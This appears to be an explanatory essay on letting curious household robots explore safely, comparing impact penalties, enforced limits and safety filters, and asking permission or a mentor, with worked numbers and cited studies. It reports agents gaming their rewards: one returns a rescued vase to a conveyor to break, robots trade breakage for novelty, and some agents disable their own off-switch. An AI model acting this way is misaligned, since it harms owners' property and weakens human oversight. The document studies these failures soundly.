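Reachability is 1 for the state the robot is in, 0 for a state it can never reach, and in between for a state that takes time to reach. The penalty for moving a chair is small because the robot can put it back, while the penalty for smashing a vase is larger because the robot can no longer reach any state with that vase intact.

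The choice of baseline matters a lot. If the baseline is the room as the robot first found it, a meal that somebody eats counts as a deviation, so the robot has an incentive to stop them from eating it. If the baseline is the room as it would be had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own useful work. In one test, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the consequences of each action over time with those of doing nothing at that moment. In their small grid worlds, this baseline worked well with relative reachability.

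Attainable utility preservation is a close relative. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. In simple form:

total reward = task reward − λ × average over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on extra goal *i* after that action, and λ has the same role as β. The reasoning is that a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, including goals the designer forgot, so random goals can substitute for the right one. Five random goals were enough in a crate-pushing test.

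The agent passed five tests of this kind, among them not pushing a crate into a corner, not bumping into a pacing person and not disabling its own off-switch. A version that had no model for planning failed the off-switch test.

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and decay. The agent's reward did not depend on certain green patterns, and the researchers measured side effects by how badly the agent disturbed them. On the task with randomly appearing cells, an agent with one extra goal, which software derived from random exploration, caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. On another task, the method removed only about a quarter of the side effects.

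These penalties give much weaker protection during learning than once the policy is finished. In the standard SafeLife set-up, the penalty began only after the agent had spent 100,000 steps acting at random and another million learning its extra goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it "can still make expensive mistakes during training". A home robot would have to do this part of its learning outside the home. All three studies also combined the penalty with a task reward, so it is uncertain how well the penalty would work against a strong curiosity reward.

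### What enough novelty can buy

Impact penalties, empowerment and side-effect penalties all enter the robot's reward by addition. If the sum is all that counts, then enough of one term makes up for a loss in another:

the robot accepts the damage whenever *w* × novelty > β × harm

Suppose a robot penalized using relative reachability is in a room with three vases. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are eight possible states if we ignore everything else. Breaking the first vase puts four of the eight out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking the second puts two more out of reach and adds 0.25, and breaking the third adds 0.125. With β = 10, the penalties are 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

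Suppose each broken vase earns the robot 3 in weighted novelty. Breaking one vase gives it a net loss of 2, and breaking two gives it a net loss of 1.5. But breaking three earns 9 and incurs a penalty of 8.75, so a robot that plans far enough ahead breaks all three. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would change these numbers, and a higher β would prevent the breakages. The designer still has to choose a β high enough to outweigh the novelty of everything in the house, including things bought later.

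The type of curiosity matters as much as the penalty. Suppose a gate separates the robot from the unpredictable dog in the earlier example, and the robot receives a single penalty of 100 for breaking the gate. A reward for prediction error gives the robot at least 0.25 a second for watching the dog, so without discounting it recovers the 100 in under seven minutes. A reward for learning progress would give it at most 0.25 in total after the first sighting, so it would leave the gate intact. A penalty works far better against a reward that runs out, which is a good reason to take the first view seriously.

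A penalty of 100 for breaking a gate doesn't rule out risky manoeuvres, because the robot weighs the chance of harm as well as its size. If a manoeuvre has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the gate, the expected penalty is only 0.1, which even a reward of 0.25 outweighs, and a home offers many manoeuvres like this.

In *Getting Priorities Right*, Al-Husaini and Rolf tested a simulated agent in a 7-by-7 grid where some squares restored its health and others damaged it. The agent's reward was the sum of a health reward and a curiosity reward for entering squares it had seldom visited. Its health total was significantly negative in 43.77% of time steps, and in 91.37% in a larger grid.

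They compared this with a rule that scores each objective separately:

value = − Σ e^−(*V*ₖ − *c*ₖ)

*V*ₖ is the expected total reward for objective *k*, and *c*ₖ is a priority that the designer assigns, here 5 for health and 0 for curiosity. Suppose one plan has expected rewards of −3 for health and 10 for curiosity, and another has 2 for health and 3 for curiosity. Simple addition ranks the first plan higher, by 7 to 5. Under the exponential rule, the first plan scores about −2,981 and the second about −20, so the agent chooses the second plan, which is better for its health. With this rule, health was significantly negative in only 1.07% of steps in the small grid and 2.15% in the large one, and the agent still explored well.

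The comparison may be slightly unfair to the summed reward, because Al-Husaini and Rolf set the size of the curiosity reward by hand beforehand, and a smaller one might have done less damage. But the result shows that changing how rewards are combined can matter as much as changing the rewards themselves. To use the rule in a home, a designer would replace the agent's health with the condition of the household's belongings.

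In Huang and colleagues' combined signal, the surprise needed to offset a penalty also rises steeply as the penalty grows. With the midpoint at 2, a surprise of about 0.14 offsets a penalty of 1, but it takes a surprise of about 218 to offset a penalty of 4. Both formulas strongly discourage severe harm, but neither rules it out as a hard constraint would.

### Harm that leaves no force reading

A penalty can only depend on what the robot senses. Huang and colleagues define impact as a rise in force at the fingertips. If a glass slips out of the robot's fingers and shatters on the floor, the force at the fingertips falls, so the impact is zero. Slowly tearing a photograph in half takes very little force. The robot could avoid any penalty in both cases and still ruin something the owner can't replace.

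Adding a camera or microphone would let the robot detect glass fragments. Huang and colleagues would have preferred to base the acceptability curve on the real probability of damage, but they lacked the data. A simulator that models damage, such as the one in *OopsieVerse* (2026), might supply some of that data for common objects.

Sentimental value is harder to account for, because sensors can't detect that a chipped mug belonged to somebody's father. Fear is also harder. A robot that rolls silently up to a sleeping child exerts no force on the child and can roll away again, so relative reachability would impose almost no penalty.

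As a partial answer, Turner and colleagues suggest first training an agent to handle vases and to clean, then keeping those skills as extra goals when it moves on to a more ambitious task. It would then avoid breaking vases and making messes without a separate penalty for each. This should work for harms that interfere with a task the robot knows, but it would not stop the robot from reading a letter and putting it back exactly where it was. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has the robot learn the severity of side effects from people's feedback, which means the household still has to supervise it.

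### Whose price it is

Designers who add rewards together knowingly let the robot trade one against another, and they have a reasonable defence. Huang and colleagues think the rewards should encode how much gentleness the robot may give up for a task, so that a higher reward for an important task makes a harder touch acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar case using an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid the robot to break eggs, even when someone wants an omelette. A penalty can instead be set so that the robot goes around a vase on its shortest path but still breaks the eggs.

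Households already accept some risk in return for learning, for example when they let a child help with the washing-up. The penalty weight, λ, at least makes the amount of risk explicit. Turner and colleagues suggest choosing λ cautiously, by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. At high values the agent is safe because it does very little, and in SafeLife a large enough penalty made it stop moving altogether.

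The rewards and penalties that suit learning may be very different from those that suit a household. In the fragile-block task, a success earned a reward of 5 and a breakage carried a penalty of 0.5. On those two numbers alone, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 11, because one good press offsets ten broken blocks. That is fine for a simulated block. If the block were a wine glass and the owner wanted 99 successes for every breakage, the penalty would have to be 495.

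At a penalty of 0.5, the hand with only a task reward had already stopped touching the block. Adding curiosity about the penalty made it touch the block again, but Huang and colleagues did not test penalties anywhere near 495, and one that large might well outweigh the curiosity. A designer could set different penalties for different objects, provided that the robot can tell them apart and somebody has told it what they are worth. Many owners would not name a price for an heirloom, and a weighted sum can represent that only with a penalty so large that the robot stays out of the room.

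## Exploring inside enforced limits

The second view is that designers should build limits into the robot and then leave its curiosity unchanged. An owner who would not put a price on an heirloom wants a limit, and a penalty is a poor substitute. The robot may choose whichever action would teach it most from those it has good evidence are safe, but it may not try any others, however much it would learn.

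The main advantage of an enforced limit is that no amount of novelty reward can justify crossing it. If a robot were only penalized for breaking a gate to watch the dog, the novelty reward could outweigh the penalty. The designer would then have to guess how interesting the rest of the house is to set the penalty high enough. With enforced limits, a manufacturer could also change the curiosity signal in a software update without reworking the limits.

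A safety filter is a separate check that can override unsafe commands to a robot, even when they come from a person. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot arm handling an open bag of sweets while a filter predicted from camera images whether they would spill. When a remote operator lifted the closed end of the bag too quickly, the filter took over and stopped the sharp pull. The same filter, unchanged, also guarded two learned policies, one strong and one weak. A safety filter could check commands from a curious policy in the same way.

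### What a budget allows

The standard way to write down a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. It has the same states, actions and rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a second number called the cost and a budget *d*:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

The cost might be 1 for each broken object, or the energy of each collision. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes. Suppose a broken glass costs 10 and the budget is 1 per evening. A robot that breaks a glass on one evening in ten has an expected cost of 1 per evening, so it stays within budget while breaking about 36 glasses a year.

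A stricter kind of limit applies at every step, for example that the impact must never exceed 3 N. Setting this limit low enough also keeps the average impact low, but a robot with a low average impact can still exceed 3 N at some steps.

It also matters when the limit begins to apply. Many algorithms for constrained problems produce a final policy that stays within the budget, but exceed the budget while learning it. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a robot learning in a kitchen can break real glasses. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) therefore require the robot to stay within the budget in every episode, including the first, although they accept that it may do its task badly at first.

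### Permission by pessimistic forecast

Most methods that keep a robot within limits while it learns work in a similar way. The robot starts with behaviour already known to be safe. It learns a model that predicts what its actions will do and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The robot may take an action only if a pessimistic reading of the prediction is acceptable. Data from these actions reduce the uncertainty, so more actions become permissible.

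Huang and colleagues' fragile block, which broke at an impact above 3 N, makes a convenient example. Suppose a robot uses a margin of two standard deviations:

pessimistic impact = predicted impact + 2 × standard deviation

| Push | Predicted impact | Standard deviation | Pessimistic impact | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 N | 0.4 N | 2.3 N | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 N | 0.9 N | 3.3 N | No |
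| Unfamiliar but gentler | 1.0 N | 0.9 N | 2.8 N | Yes |

The robot expects the same impact from the first two pushes but is allowed to try only the one it knows well. It can learn about the other by trying the gentler version. If that lowers the harder push's standard deviation from 0.9 to 0.7, its pessimistic impact falls to 2.9 N and the robot is allowed to try it.

The standard deviation here measures reducible uncertainty, which is also the basis of several of the better curiosity rewards. A robot with such a reward would prefer the gentler unfamiliar push to the familiar one. It will often choose a permitted action close to the limit, because greater uncertainty both raises an action's reward and reduces its safety margin.

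How often the robot breaks the limit depends on the size of the margin. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies more than two standard deviations above the prediction about 2.3% of the time. A robot that made 100 different pushes, each with a pessimistic impact of exactly 3 N, would break the limit about twice. With a margin of three standard deviations, it would do so about once in 740 pushes. The formal methods usually need an even wider margin, because they must keep the probability of even one error small across all the forecasts made during learning.

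A permitted action must also leave the robot a safe way back. For example, a robot should not lift a full tray, even if the lift itself is safe, unless it can safely put the tray down. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) requires that any new state be safe, that the robot can return from it to where it started, and that the robot can reach the state safely even if its movements go slightly wrong.

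Their main household example is a table of opaque bottles that look alike but differ in weight and balance. The robot must push through them to reach a goal without tipping any bottle past a set angle. It learns how each bottle responds to the gripper's position relative to that bottle, so old data stay useful after the bottle moves. It then enters only positions that are safe for every bottle. The researchers tested the approach in simulation and demonstrated it on a real arm.

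With several bottles, however, the robot is no longer guaranteed a way back, because moving one bottle can block a route that used to be safe. Shinde and colleagues also assume that the bottles barely affect one another, which is less likely to hold in a crowded pantry.

The method also lets a stuck robot shrink its safety margin by 1% at a time, down to a set minimum, which calls for more caution in a home. In the 3 N example, 19 reductions would bring the margin from 2 standard deviations to about 1.65. If the set minimum allowed it, the robot could then make the unfamiliar push it had originally refused, without having learned anything more about it. Shinde and colleagues suggest that the robot could report the change to a user before it moves, which seems the better choice around other people's breakable belongings.

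### Three recent methods

Wendl and colleagues start from a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, gives the robot an intrinsic reward for visiting states where its model is uncertain, so it is a real example of curiosity inside a limit. Before each action, the robot adds up

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy

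The cautious policy takes over if adding an action's pessimistic cost to the cost already accumulated would reach the budget. If the budget is 10 and the robot has accumulated 4, it may try an action with a pessimistic cost of 5, because the total is 9, but not one with a pessimistic cost of 7.

The robot plans riskier behavior inside its learned model. An imagined attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, and the robot receives, as its reward, a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from then on. The robot therefore looks for plans that do better than the cautious policy without making it step in.

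The proof shows that, with high probability, the expected safety penalty stays within its limit in every episode. In simulation, the algorithm stayed within the limit on all five tasks where it started with an inaccurate model. Wendl and colleagues then trained a small remote-controlled racing car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car finished with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its collision limit throughout.

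*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertainty by drawing many possible models of the world and requiring each plan to stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to reality, the plan is safe in reality too. This can take many models. If one model in a hundred is close enough, the robot needs 299 to be 95% sure of including a good one, and with 30 the chance is only 26%. The researchers used 30 in their simpler simulations and five on hardware, and report that far fewer models than the theory requires were enough in practice.

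This approach to curiosity is unusual and would suit a household. It requires the robot's plan to pass through at least a minimum amount of uncertainty, and gives no bonus for exploring. The robot adds no detours if the best plan for the task already meets the minimum, and it stops exploring when no safe plan can. A robot built this way would stop opening cupboards for practice once it had little left to learn from the safe ones.

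Vignola and colleagues also used a racing car. They first collected 25,000 steps of real driving with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on the earlier policy and stayed within its safety budget, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average forecast, ignoring disagreement among the models, did worse on the same safety measure.

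Both methods limit only expected cost, and both need someone to return the robot to a starting position between episodes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its algorithm, SageDynX, accepts a plan only if, under every model that fits the data so far, the robot would stay within its limits at every step and finish in a region known to be safe. Among those plans, it looks for one that could reach an informative state under at least one of the models. The robot must always have a route back to the safe region, but it can replan along the way and seldom has to go back.

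In simulations of a drone and a racing car, SageDynX's shortfall from ideal performance was about a tenth that of the alternatives, one of which explored before starting the task. Planning a sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real use.

| Method | What stays within its limit | What the guarantee assumes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost in every episode | A cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model | Simulations; real racing car, five runs |
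| Vignola and colleagues | Expected cost in every episode | A bound on the starting model's error; one policy that is safe despite it | Simulations; real racing car, three runs |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Every state and command, at every step | A known safe region; a bound on random disturbances | Simulated drone and car, ten runs each |

The car results are encouraging because the cars learned on hardware without exceeding their budgets, but they are not yet a proof that a real machine will stay within its budget. Vignola and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover the neural networks that drove the car. Wendl and colleagues also used neural networks, and their guarantee holds only if the networks' uncertainty estimates are accurate. In both experiments, the car was the only thing that moved by itself, and a motion-capture system tracked it.

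The difference between a limit and a penalty is also less clear in software than in theory. Vignola and colleagues enforced the limits in their simpler simulations through fixed penalties in the planner, and they note that a procedure requiring more computation could enforce them more tightly. One of their three methods for sampling models slightly exceeded the limit in a task with a pole on a cart. A designer who promises a hard constraint should therefore check how the planner enforces it.

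Even a perfect planner would leave some skills undiscovered. For example, a sticky drawer might stay shut under a light pull and open safely under a firm pull if the robot braces the cabinet with its other hand, but anything in between would jerk the drawer out onto the floor. A robot that moves only in small steps between safe actions will never reach the firm pull. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can find such disconnected behaviours while trying only safe ones. Somebody would have to demonstrate the firm pull or teach it in simulation.

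### Toddlers, pets and the assumptions

These guarantees depend on a safe starting point, a suitable kind of model and a limit on something the robot can measure. A manufacturer might be able to provide all three for a robot washing dishes alone, but each is harder to provide around children and pets.

Vignola and colleagues explain that a robot needs a safe starting point because nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge. Even standing still, the obvious candidate for a home robot, can be dangerous. Someone could trip over a robot standing on a dark landing, and a child could reach the hot pan in the hand of a robot that has frozen. The safe region in SageDynX must also stay safe for as long as the robot might need it. An empty corner of the kitchen stops meeting that condition if the dog lies down there.

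Learned safety filters have another problem at the start, because they need examples of failures. *When World Models Lie* (2026) trained a filter for a simulated arm on 3,000 scripted attempts, of which 1,286 were failures. No household would tolerate anywhere near that many failures, so they would have to come from a simulator or a laboratory.

All three methods, like Caron and colleagues' proof, assume that the world follows fixed rules with some random disturbance. This assumption fails for a toddler, who may run towards the robot because it moved. A designer could treat the child's movements as random disturbance and allow for the worst case. But if a toddler can run at 2 metres a second and the robot plans 3 seconds ahead, the child could be anywhere within 6 metres, which covers most living rooms, so the robot would have to stand still. A smaller allowance would let the robot work,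 but the guarantee would fail whenever the child moved faster than the designer expected. Prajapat and colleagues concede that their worst-case bound on disturbances may be too cautious and suggest replacing it with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

A learned model can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations unlike those it was trained on. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that a safety filter may therefore classify an unfamiliar, risky situation as safe. They treat high reducible uncertainty as a hazard in itself, and in tests on a robot arm their filter caught potential failures early. *When World Models Lie* similarly adjusts the filter according to how wrong the model appears to be. In its simulated test under ordinary model errors, that filter had the fewest failures of the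 methods compared and a similar success rate. Both methods would make a robot more careful around a new puppy, but wouldn't help it predict what the puppy will do.

The measurement problem has the clearest experimental evidence. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary and a thermal camera, but failed 85% of the time with only the ordinary camera, because hot wax and slightly cooler wax can look much the same.

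The ordinary camera's images supplied only about 22% of the information needed to tell whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for the thermal images. A standard accuracy score would have partly hidden this problem, because a simple classifier using the ordinary images was still right 87% of the time. Most of the images showed safe wax, so a classifier could score well while missing many of the dangerous cases.

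In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera showed spills after they happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made that mistake only once.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy found two partial remedies that work even if the finished robot has only an ordinary camera. The first uses the thermal camera during training, so the model learns that temperature matters and which visible signs go with it. The second makes the filter more cautious where its forecasts have proved unreliable. Both made the arm safer but more hesitant.

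Sensors can measure heat and weight but not fear, so any limit on fear would depend on the robot's guess from faces, sounds and movements. If the robot guesses that a frightened person feels no fear, the constraint permits the action, even if the mathematics behind it is rigorous.

### Caps on force, speed and distance

Defenders of the second view can answer that some limits don't depend on understanding the scene. A speed cap works even if the room is dark, the camera is broken or the robot has never met the child nearby. Industrial robots that work near people already use such limits. A designer can put them in the motor controllers, below the learning software, so that the robot can't learn to change them in pursuit of a curiosity reward.

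The force of a collision depends on how fast the robot is moving, how heavy the moving part is and how stiff the contact is. If the contact behaves like a simple spring and the person doesn't move back, then

peak force = speed × √(moving mass × stiffness)

An arm with a moving mass of 4 kg, travelling at 0.25 metres a second, hits with a peak force of 50 N if the contact stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre. Halving the speed halves the force to 25 N. A soft cover that cuts the stiffness to a quarter does the same, and the two together reduce the force to 12.5 N. A lighter arm also reduces it. A cap on motor force limits how hard the robot can squeeze a hand in a drawer, but it does not prevent the blow from an arm that is already moving.

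Distance monitoring tries to prevent moving contact altogether. The robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it, so it needs a distance of at least

person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves at 0.5, reacts in 0.2 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time, and the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.075 while braking, so the required distance is just under a metre. In a narrow hallway, the robot would have to stop every time someone came past. If it slowed to 0.1 metres a second and could brake in 0.06 seconds, it would still need about 0.44 metres, mostly because of the person's speed.

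Unlike a speed cap, distance monitoring has to detect people and pets. It doesn't have to identify them or predict what they will do, which makes the task much easier than anticipating a toddler's behavior. However, its sensors may still miss a cat asleep behind a half-open door.

The case for enforced limits is strong for injuries from direct contact. Low speed, limited force, a light arm and a soft surface reduce harm even when the robot's model of the world is completely wrong. Robots should have these protections whatever their designers think about curiosity, and the protections make it more reasonable to let a robot learn from contact.

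Force limits do much less to protect belongings. An empty wine glass weighs about 2 N. If the coefficient of friction between the glass and the worktop is 0.4, a sideways push of 0.8 N will slide it, so a robot that never exceeds 3 N can still push it over the edge. A cap below 0.8 N would prevent this, but the robot would then be unable to open the fridge. To apply a low cap near glasses and a higher one at the fridge door, the robot has to recognise both, so the limit again depends on understanding the scene.

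Physical caps also don't prevent harm that a robot causes without touching anyone. For example, a robot can open a stair gate slowly and gently, with nobody within a metre, and a toddler can find the gate open ten minutes later.

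## Asking the household before trying

Supporters of the third view want the robot to ask permission before it tries anything unfamiliar, because occupants know things that designers who have never seen the home cannot write into a reward or a limit. A parent could have told the robot to leave the stair gate shut. Occupants also know when the toddler will wake, whose father drank from the chipped mug, and why the back door has to stay closed while the cat is in.

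A robot should also ask when it can correctly predict that an experiment will do no harm, because people are entitled to refuse an experiment in their own home without giving a reason. A guest who looks through your wardrobe has wronged you even if he knew beforehand that he would break nothing and leave it exactly as it was.

Asking can also solve a problem that trial and error cannot. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem Heaven or Hell. A learner has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and it can't tell from experience which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may never recover, but a person who knows can tell it.

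### Act, ask or refrain

Suppose a trial has a 2% chance of causing €80 of damage. The expected damage is €1.60, so a question that takes up €0.50 worth of somebody's attention is worth asking. If the chance is only 0.2%, the expected damage is €0.16, and the question costs more than it saves.

The robot can also drop the idea. Write *p* for the chance of damage, *D* for its cost, *q* for the cost of a question, and *b* for what the household gains from the trial, such as a robot that can open the sticky drawer. If the person who answers knows whether the trial would do damage, then

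value of acting = *b* − *pD*

value of asking = (1 − *p*)*b* − *q*

value of refraining = 0

| Chance of damage | Gain from the trial | Act | Ask | Refrain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €3.00 | €1.40 | €2.44 | 0 | Ask |
| 2% | €0.30 | −€1.30 | −€0.21 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.2% | €3.00 | €2.84 | €2.49 | 0 | Act |
| 0.2% | €0.30 | €0.14 | −€0.20 | 0 | Act |

A robot deciding whether to try something has to weigh the gain to the household. If it used its own intrinsic reward instead, it would seldom refrain, because that reward is highest for unfamiliar trials.

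Average damage is a fair guide to whether the robot should ask when the owner can replace what breaks. Over 500 trials, each with a 0.2% chance of breakage, acting without asking causes about €80 of expected damage, while asking every time would cost €250. But if every trial risks the same photograph album, the album has only about a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) of surviving them all. An owner who would pay €1,000 to keep the album faces an expected loss of €2 per trial, four times the cost of a question. If no sum would make up for the loss, the robot should ask or refrain, however small the chance of damage.

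These sums also treat everyone in the home as one person. If a trial has a 0.2% chance of damaging a lodger's €80 headphones, skipping the question saves the owner €0.50 and costs the lodger an expected €0.16. The total cost is lower, but the lodger bears a risk for the owner's convenience. The owner could replace the headphones, but nobody can compensate a child for a burned hand in the same way. When one person would benefit and another could be harmed, the robot should ask the person at risk or refrain, even if the sums favour acting.

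### Asking when more than one answer looks right

A robot can use this rule only if it can estimate its own uncertainty. Language models, which can plan a robot's actions step by step, are often confidently wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system built to correct for this.

In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The software keeps every option with a probability above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose, and the person can also stop the robot.

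A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold. The researchers collect *N* example situations, label the right answer in each, and calculate

score = 1 − probability that the model gave to the right answer

The method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, for a permitted error rate ε, takes the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, that is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. The robot asks a question if the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, because both options are kept. It doesn't ask if the plastic bowl gets 0.9, since only that option is kept. The right answer will be among the kept options at least 85% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter setting so that it can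 keep reusing the same examples.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. They aimed for 75% success, and over 50 trials the arm succeeded in 74%, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule that used no calibration, the arm asked in every trial and did about as well. On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked in 67% of trials and raised the success rate from 51% to 76%. In a test without the robot, using a language model that was worse at these multiple-choice questions, KnowNo still met its target but asked 86% of the time.

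This guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the examples, and a curious robot will keep leaving that mix because it looks for the unfamiliar. Picking the wrong fruit and microwaving the metal bowl also count equally towards the error rate. KnowNo is designed to clarify what a person meant by an instruction, but self-directed practice involves no instruction. A designer could change the options to "allowed" and "not allowed", but would then need hundreds of labelled examples of trials in homes. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples, and they suggest that future robots could collect such data from their owners.

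### Asking what the robot may change

A more direct approach is to ask the user about anything a plan would disturb. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) that a robot sort the features of a home into free, locked and unknown. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

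In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. It can cross a clean carpet, or it can open a door after either moving one of two boxes or walking around them. The algorithm first works out which permissions could affect the robot's plan. Those for a third box and another door could not, so the robot never asks about them.

The robot may interrupt the user only once, with a question about a limited number of features. It chooses the question whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose it may ask about only one feature. The route over the carpet takes 10 seconds, the route around the boxes and through the door takes 20, and the only route it already knows is allowed takes 40. If it asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the carpet is off limits and it takes the 40-second route when the door would have been fine, which wastes 20 seconds. If it asks about the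 door, the worst outcome is that the door is off limits when the carpet would have been fine, which wastes 30. The robot therefore asks about the carpet.

Sometimes a robot knows of no permitted route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, looked for the fewest questions a robot could ask to find one or show that none exists. Suppose both routes to a switch cross a rug, and one also involves moving a chair and the other a plant. The chance of permission is 50% for the rug and 60% each for the chair and the plant. A robot that asks about the rug first needs 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. A robot that starts with the chair or the plant, because permission is more likely, needs 2.24.

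Curiosity would reduce these savings. The third box doesn't matter to a robot whose only task is to turn off a switch, but a robot with an intrinsic reward for handling unfamiliar objects has a reason to move every box in the house, so it would have to consider asking about all of them.

### Learning from a mentor

Mentor theory is about whether a learner can avoid disaster by asking a mentor for help and still end up needing little of it. The mentor, a person or a policy already known to be safe, chooses the action when the learner asks.

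*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among the models it finds most plausible. Suppose a robot gives a 70% probability to a model in which shaking a jar is worth 1, 26% to one in which it is worth 0.8, and 4% to one in which shaking breaks the jar and is worth 0. If the robot is 95% pessimistic, it adds models in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds 95%. The first two total 96%, so its worst case is 0.8 and it may shake the jar. If it is 97% pessimistic, it has to include the third model, so its worst case is 0 and it leaves the decision to a mentor.

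Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event, for a broad class of events that its designers don't need to list. For example, if nobody has ever shut the cat in the tumble dryer, the robot almost certainly won't either. However, the calculation is intractable in general, and because the pessimism is meant to discourage novelty, the robot would leave most experiments to its mentor.

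Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could have avoided one every time. The learner can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and if an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. It can then mostly follow its best guess of what the mentor would do. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever the situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Both the added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking then approach zero.

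They may approach it slowly. The upper limit on the number of questions grows roughly as

*T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2))

where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. If we ignore the constants, 10,000 decisions correspond to about 2,150 questions when *n* is 1 and about 8,030 when *n* is 10. A kitchen takes far more than ten numbers to describe. The real number of questions could be well below this limit, but the theorem doesn't promise an owner that the robot will stop asking within a year.

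The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues shows that a learner with a mentor can earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, with no prior knowledge of its environment and no resets. This makes mentors attractive for homes, where Wendl and colleagues' method would need a safe starting policy and somebody to reset the robot. But the learner only approaches the mentor's standard. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use the system unless there is a mentor who is almost always safe.

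A mentor also differs from an occupant at a permission gate by showing the robot what they would do themselves instead of judging what it proposes to do. A parent demonstrating what to do about the medicine cupboard would walk past it. The theorems therefore give more support to robots that ask for demonstrations than to robots that ask for permission to experiment.

### The cost of being asked

If a robot practised 20 times a day and asked as often as KnowNo did on the sorting task, it would interrupt the household during about 18 of those trials. At €0.50 an interruption, that comes to about €9 a day, or €270 a month. The €0.50 is invented, because Ren and colleagues counted requests for help but did not measure how much time each one took or how much it annoyed people. A question over breakfast probably bothers people much less than one during a phone call or at three in the morning.

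Limiting the number of questions reduces this burden. The household might allow three a day, and the robot would ask those whose answers would be most useful. Once it has used them up, it should not try anything that still needs permission. Otherwise, the household would lose its protection on the days when the robot had the most unfamiliar things to try.

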